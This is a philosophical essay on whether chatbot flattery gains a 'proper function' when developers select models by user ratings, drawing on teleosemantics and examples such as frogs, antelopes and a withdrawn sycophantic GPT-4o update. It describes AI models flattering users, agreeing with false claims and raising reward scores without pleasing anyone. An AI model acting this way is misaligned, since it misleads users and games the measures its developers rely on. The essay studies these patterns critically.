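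Boudry's point about deception doesn't apply to flattery either. When a developer trains on users' ratings or builds on the version users liked best, the traits of later models can depend on how well earlier flattery worked, which is the sort of feedback he thinks deployed models lack. He also quotes the technology writer Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. But a trait can have a proper function without whole systems struggling to survive, as long as its effect helps determine which weights or training procedures the developer copies.

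Boudry and Friederich also consider it gratuitous to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders into copying them, because people's liking for floppy ears already explains why spaniels have them. That explanation removes the need to talk about manipulation, but not, as a sceptic might argue, the need to talk about functions. To say that spaniels have floppy ears because earlier spaniels' ears charmed people is already to explain the ears by a selected effect.

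### How Darwinian must the process be?

AI development can differ greatly from a textbook case of Darwinian evolution and still produce proper functions, because many of the differences are irrelevant to Millikan's definition.

| Feature | Paradigm Darwinian evolution | AI development | What a proper function requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects | Blind survival and reproduction | Mostly people with aims | Either will do |
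| Source of variation | Largely random mutation | Engineers and training | Either will do |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes very large | Any size, if the trait still gets copied |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also borrowed from other companies | Copying, from whatever source |
| What success depends on | Largely the individual's own features | Also price, marketing and distribution | The trait's own effect must make a difference |

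The last row shows where a weakly Darwinian process can fail to produce functions. If a model succeeds only because of its price or distribution, that success gives none of its traits a function, however many successors it has. Large changes between models can also keep traits from gaining functions, because a model made with a mostly new recipe may not copy the old one's flattery at all.

A trait doesn't gain a function just because the people doing the selecting overlook it. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. The breeders didn't intend the poison, but they also didn't keep the plants because of it, so breeding gave it no function. Flattery that a developer overlooks would likewise gain no function from selection unless it raised the score the developer relied on.

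Foresight makes an important difference because a human breeder can discover which traits are being selected and intervene. If a company measures flattery and finds that it raises ratings, the company must either remove the flattery or knowingly keep it as a means of pleasing users. Unintended functions are therefore most likely to arise where a developer relies on a broad score without checking which traits contribute to it.

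## Which effect would be the function, and what would count as failure?

Even if a chatbot's agreeableness has a function, it is unclear which one, because each of its effects leads to another. A pleased user gives a good rating, comes back the next day and eventually pays for a subscription. Its function might be to please people, win ratings or earn money, and a reply can do one of these without the others.

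### A frog and an antelope

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which in its pond is usually a fly it can eat. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this case to ask what the frog's visual system is for detecting. If flies and small, dark, moving things always turned up together, snapping at one was exactly as useful to the frog's ancestors as snapping at the other, so their history can't show which one the system is for detecting. A frog that snaps at a pellet someone rolls past makes a mistake if the system is for detecting flies, but not if it is for detecting small, dark, moving things.

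Karen Neander's antelope example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is closer to the chatbot. Some antelopes have an altered form of haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen. They can therefore live on higher ground, where they find richer pasture, stay healthier and leave more offspring. Each effect led to the next, and all of them helped the altered haemoglobin to spread, so under the etiological theory they all seem to be its function.

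Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of doesn't identify which effect would be the function. It excludes side effects such as the heart's thumping, but every step from agreement to revenue may have helped an agreeable chatbot get copied.

### Three answers

David Papineau proposes taking the most specific effect as the function. On his account, we divide the system into parts until the trait appears as a single part, and the trait's function is whatever that part immediately does. For the haemoglobin, this is taking up oxygen. For agreeableness, it is probably pleasing the user. But someone could divide the chatbot more finely and treat the habit of opening with "You're right" as a part, whose immediate effect is telling users that they are right. The function therefore depends on where the division stops, and philosophers dispute whether Papineau's proposal fully removes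 the indeterminacy.

Millikan looks instead at the needs of the consumer, the mechanism that uses the signal. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes it. That mechanism spread because it brought in food, which it could do only when the signal coincided with food, so for Millikan the signal is about food.

The obvious consumer of a chatbot's agreement is the user, but users need different things. Someone in mourning may need comfort, while someone checking a tax return needs to hear about mistakes. The consumer could also be the company's selection procedure, which uses people's reactions to choose a version and requires only a high rating. Millikan's answer therefore gives agreeableness a definite function only after someone has decided who or what the consumer is.

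A third answer includes the whole chain of effects, in causal order. Agreeableness is for pleasing users, thereby winning ratings, and thereby getting the model copied. The order is a matter of fact, since agreeableness won ratings by pleasing people. This seems the best answer for agreeableness because it doesn't require picking one effect and ignoring the rest, though it means that a reply can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

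| What happens | If the function is to please | If the function is to win ratings | If the function is the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is pleased but doesn't rate the reply | Success | Failure | Success at the first step only |
| The user is annoyed but presses thumbs-up by accident | Failure | Success by luck | Failure at the first step |
| The user is pleased, gives a good rating and never returns | Success | Success | Success as far as the rating |

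If the function is to win ratings, agreeable replies nearly always fail, because users rate very few of them. Winning ratings could still be the function, since something can have a function it rarely performs. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru repeats Millikan's example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although most never do.

Capraru also thinks that functions come in degrees, because some past effects explain more than others about why a thing exists. Playing music is a function of a smartphone, but to a lesser degree than communicating is. Similarly, revenue may explain only a little of a chatbot's agreeableness if the company chose between versions by their ratings and looked at its income once a year.

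### One trait, several channels

The chain also differs between channels of selection. When a developer trains on a reward model, a habit spreads if it raises the score, even if it pleases nobody. The premature goodbyes in Meta's experiment may have had no function except to raise a score. In a test on users, a habit spreads if it makes people use the model more. When a company imitates a competitor's friendly tone, the relevant effect is whichever one its staff noticed.

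These effects can conflict. Suppose two replies are equally flattering, but one satisfies the user, who gives it a heart and leaves, while the other ends with a question that keeps the conversation going. Training on hearts would favour the first, and a test that counts messages would favour the second. Meta's versions trained on hearts did ask fewer follow-up questions. If a model has gone through both the training and the test, its agreeable manner could have two functions and perform one at the expense of the other.

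Capraru's theory allows for this, because it lets a thing have different functions for the different parties that brought it about. For the government, a bridge's function may be trade; for the architect, beauty; and for some politicians, winning votes. Likewise, for the company, the function of agreeableness could be to keep customers, and for the users who rated it, to reassure.

### How functions lapse

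Ostrich wings are no longer for flying, although ostriches wouldn't exist if their distant ancestors hadn't flown. An etiological theory that counts the whole of history therefore wrongly implies that the wings are still for flying. In 1994 Godfrey-Smith proposed that only recent selection counts, so that a trait's function is whatever effect has recently kept it in the population.

Philip Kitcher had illustrated an awkward consequence of this with an example about moths. A wing pattern hides the moths from predators. A few moths with even better patterns appear, but insecticide happens to kill them. The old pattern has survived by luck, so selection hasn't recently maintained it, yet it still seems to be for camouflage. Godfrey-Smith accepted that if traits mostly persist through this sort of inertia, many claims about their functions are false. Peter Schwartz suggested a softer rule, under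 which a trait that has stopped varying keeps its function as long as it remains useful.

"Recent" also needs a definition. Griffiths counts back far enough that a useless trait would have shrunk noticeably, given how often variants arise and how large the population is. A trait that hasn't helped its bearers by doing F during that period is a vestige with respect to F, though it may still have another function. For example, some primates bared their teeth to prepare for an attack, and the expression later came to signal anger. In humans it only signals anger, so it is a vestige with respect to attacking.

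For chatbots, this period could be short. Suppose a company stops rewarding agreeableness, and agreeableness costs a model some accuracy, so that a blunter candidate would now win. One candidate in ten is noticeably blunter, and the company trains five for each release. The chance of at least one blunter candidate is then

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

for one release and 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96% over six. With monthly releases, agreeableness that survived for much more than half a year would need some other explanation, and its old function would have lapsed. During reinforcement learning, a model produces blunter replies all the time, so a habit under training might lose its function within days.

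Capraru objects that the rate at which variants arise shouldn't decide whether a trait still has a function. The objection is strongest for a model that stays in service without further training. Its weights never vary, so Griffiths's period never ends, and its agreeableness could keep a function indefinitely. Capraru proposes instead that a function lasts as long as past performances still help to explain why the present instances exist, with recent performances counting for more. If a company first kept a model because it pleased people, but now keeps it only because other firms' software depends on it, pleasing people gradually stops being the function. A drawback of this proposal is that it sets no date at which the function ends. Capraru also accepts that what is relevant to an explanation can depend on what the investigator wants to explain, which makes functions depend on investigators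 more than most etiologists would like.

### A rollback and a change of reward

Functions can also begin quickly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) hold that a network that got a trained model's weights by chance would have no functions, like Millikan's accidental double. They add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give it some. A few months of training on ratings could therefore give flattery a function, and the company might then want to undo it.

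Suppose training on ratings makes a chatbot more flattering from January to April, and in May the company restores the weights it had in December. This doesn't remove a function from any model, because the restored model never had the extra flattery or whatever function that flattery gained. If the company keeps the withdrawn weights on a disk, their flattery still has its history and arguably its function. But no model in service has that function any more, as with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. A later model could acquire it if the company trained that model on the withdrawn version's conversations with users.

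A rollback is also an act of selection. If the company restores the December version in response to complaints about flattery, that version has displaced a rival because it was milder. On Garson's theory, its mildness could gain the function of avoiding complaints, provided the two versions competed for the same place in the product.

A change of reward works differently, because the company keeps training the same weights. At first the model flatters as much as before, and its flattery still has the function of winning ratings, because it won them until recently. If the new reward doesn't depend on flattery, that function lapses. If the new reward is based on return visits and flattery brings people back, flattery gains a new function while the old one lapses, as happened with bared teeth. If the new reward penalises flattery, the behaviour may decline faster than the function lapses, and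 for a while the company will be suppressing a trait that still has the function of pleasing people.

### Working properly and behaving badly

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a rash business plan, and it delights him by calling the plan brilliant. If the function of the chatbot's flattery is to please users, the flattery has worked properly, even though the chatbot has failed to meet its developer's specification, which asks for honest advice. If the chatbot had instead annoyed him by pointing out the plan's flaws, it would have met the specification but failed to perform that function.

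These judgements don't contradict each other, because they compare the chatbot with different standards. One standard comes from the things earlier models did that got them copied, and the other from what the developer wrote down. Capraru follows Millikan in using "norm" for any measure that a thing can depart from. Departing from a norm in this sense isn't always bad. An average is a norm, for example, and people are often glad to be above it.

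The blunt chatbot has malfunctioned only if it still has something in it that is supposed to produce flattery, which depends on how it became blunt. The clearest malfunction is a model that flatters so clumsily that it irritates people. A model that lost its tact by accident, perhaps because the company compressed its weights to save memory, has also malfunctioned. It is like a malformed heart, which still counts as a heart. But if the company trained the flattery out and kept the result because it was blunt, the model has not malfunctioned. It is more like a snake, which has no legs to malfunction because its ancestors lost them.

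A trait that works properly can do a great deal of harm. Griffiths mentions genes that end up in more than the expected share of sperm or egg cells. One has survived this way despite its disastrous effects on animals that inherit two copies. Capraru gives the case of *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that makes infected rodents seek out cats, which eat them and so let the parasite reproduce. The function of the rodents' behaviour is to help the parasite reproduce, but that doesn't mean a healthy rodent ought to behave that way.

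A company can't excuse bad advice by saying that flattery's function is to please people, especially if the company gave flattery that function by rewarding high ratings. But knowing the function helps engineers decide what to fix. If a corrupted file made the model flatter users, engineers can repair the fault. If flattery spread because it pleased people, there may be no broken part, and they will need to change what they reward.

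### What the state behind "You're right" represents

Some philosophers also use functions to explain meaning. On their view, teleosemantics, an internal state represents something if it has the function of carrying information about that thing. This explains how a state can be inaccurate. If the frog's signal has the function of carrying information about food, the signal represents food even when a pellet sets it off.

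Suppose some internal state makes a model write "You're right" after a user makes a claim, and training strengthened this state because users liked the reply. It seems odd to say the state represents the claim as true, since whether the claim was true had nothing to do with why training strengthened the state.

The most useful starting point is Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that language models can have states that are about the world. They don't claim that models understand anything or have minds. Such a state must carry information about the world, though it can do so indirectly. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it, and a model can get information from text in a similar way. The state must also have a history of selection, which they find most clearly in training on preferences. In their example, judges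 compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Training on these choices strengthens the internal states that help the model give true answers, because those states carry information about the facts.

They restrict this argument to training in which factual accuracy is an explicit criterion. Ratings from users often have no such criterion, and a simple calculation shows what can happen without one. Imagine that users make 100 claims, all of which they believe, and that 70 are true. A model could write "You're right" whenever a claim is true or whenever the user believes it. Both policies lead to agreement on the 70 true claims, and suppose the raters always reward that. On the 30 false claims, the first policy produces a correction and the second produces agreement. If the raters notice the error in a share *c* of these cases, and reward the correction only then, the rewards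 are

tracking truth: 70 + 30*c*

tracking belief: 70 + 30(1 − *c*)

If raters notice a third of the errors, tracking truth earns 80 rewards and tracking belief earns 90. Tracking belief earns more whenever raters miss more than half of the errors. Users who rate their own conversations will probably miss most of them, since the errors are their own.

The 70 true claims are like Fodor's flies. Truth and the user's belief coincide in them, so only the false claims can show which of the two the state was selected for tracking. If tracking belief was selected over tracking truth because of the false claims, Coelho Mollo and Millière's own reasoning suggests that the state represents the user's opinion rather than whether the claim is true. The model may also have other states that represent whether the claim is true, but not use them when it writes "You're right".

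### The user's opinion or the user's pleasure?

Even if the state is about the user, it could represent what the user thinks or what would please the user. Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises the same problem. The kimu are imaginary creatures that like the sight of red and climb a hill every morning to see it. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and that is the only reason the liking for red spread. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends them uphill represents a place free of snorf. Pietroski finds this absurd, because the kimu would walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. On Neander's theory, the state represents red, because the kimu's visual system responds to red, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to snorf that the system never had.

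In the chatbot, the user's stated opinion corresponds to red, and the user's pleasure corresponds to safety from snorf. The state would therefore seem to represent the opinion on Neander's theory, and something like "agreement will please this person" on Millikan's. The theories give different results when a user states an opinion but hopes the model will argue against it. If the state leads the model to agree, it has represented the situation correctly on Neander's theory but wrongly on Millikan's.

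Researchers could at least find out what the state responds to. They could compare users who state the same opinion but differ in whether they want agreement, and then alter the state directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment of this kind on a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. When researchers changed the model's internal record of a piece from "yours" to "mine", its predictions changed to fit the altered board. A similar experiment on flattery would show which information the model uses, though defenders of Millikan and Neander could still disagree about what the state represents.

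There may also be no human phrase that describes the content correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in a 2026 blog post, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (also the title of their paper), that a model's representations may be partly or wholly alien, because the model may track whatever matters for prediction, reward or control without dividing up the world as people do. For example, the state behind "You're right" might track a mixture of opinion, mood and phrasing that has tended to precede high ratings.

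### Beliefs, facts and borrowed contact with the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a broader challenge. It argues that a model's internal features represent only statistics about which words occur together until fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's judgements of the model's answers. If so, even the careful judges in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example train a model to represent what judges believe. The paper also argues that understanding doesn't require states directed at the world, so it doesn't conclude that such a model must be incompetent.

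Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that beliefs are often a means of tracking facts. The frog detects its prey by means of light, but on Neander's theory its signal represents the prey, not the light, because selection favoured responding to the light only as a way of responding to the prey. Similarly, if careful judges' beliefs follow the facts, a model may track their beliefs as a way of tracking the facts. But this reply doesn't work for flattery, because agreement pleases users who believe a claim whether or not it is true, so tracking the belief isn't a way of tracking anything else about the claim. The challenge therefore seems right about flattery, even if it goes too far about training for accuracy.

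Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks that teleosemantics loses its force when philosophers apply it to language models at all. He grants that training involves selection but asks what the model is tested against. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world corrects it. A language model only has to produce text that people approve of. Its raters have experience of things like fires and flies, but the model receives only a number for how much they liked its answer. Cojocariu concludes that the model gets its connection to the world from them. A model trained on Earth and taken to Mars could keep advising settlers to step outside for fresh air until someone trained it on text written there.

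Part of this objection would also rule out some animal signals. Cojocariu says that in biology, selection always depends on the survival of the organism whose states have content. But a signal's success often depends on another animal's response. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn other beavers, the signal works only if they dive. So it doesn't seem to matter that the response that selects for a chatbot's agreement comes from the user.

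Cojocariu's objection is also weaker for flattery than for talk of fire. He stresses that a fly controls the frog's signal as it happens, so the signal stops when the fly goes away, whereas no fire is present when a model writes about fire. But when a model flatters a user, the user is present in the conversation, and the model's state can change as soon as the user takes back a claim. Cojocariu could answer that the model still has only the user's words and would respond the same way to a script that nobody believed. That would be a reason to say that the state represents what the user has written rather than what the user thinks, but it wouldn't show that the state represents nothing.

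### What the words mean

None of this settles what the reply itself means. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that philosophers have been asking whether models meet the conditions for having meaningful mental states, when they should ask whether models meet the conditions for using words meaningfully. Grindrod argues that a model's output can be meaningful because it depends on a public language that existed before any particular speaker, even if nothing inside the model has a meaning of its own.

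Grindrod applies Millikan's theory of language, among others. On her theory, people copy words from one another, and a word has a function because of what earlier uses of it did for speakers and hearers. If a model's "You're right" is a copy of the phrase people use to tell each other they are right, it inherits that function. The phrase then means that the user is right, whatever the model state that produces it represents. When the user is wrong, the sentence is false, even though the disposition to produce it is working properly.

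Grindrod also doubts that fine-tuning could give a model's states their meaning, because models are already impressive before it and so marginal a procedure seems unlikely to make the difference. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a model's performance is separate from whether its states mean anything, so fine-tuning may add little ability and still introduce a new standard of success. The reply seems right, and it also applies to flattery. A short period of training on ratings could change the function of the state behind "You're right" without changing the model's command of English.

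The two functions are connected, though, because flattery pleases people partly because of what the words mean. Griffiths compares the pigeon's useless long tail to the yellow stripes on a harmless insect, which are there to make other animals think it dangerous. The stripes protect the insect only while enough striped insects really do sting. Similarly, "You're right" is pleasant to hear because people often say it when it is true. If chatbots said it to everyone about everything, users would probably stop believing it or enjoying it.
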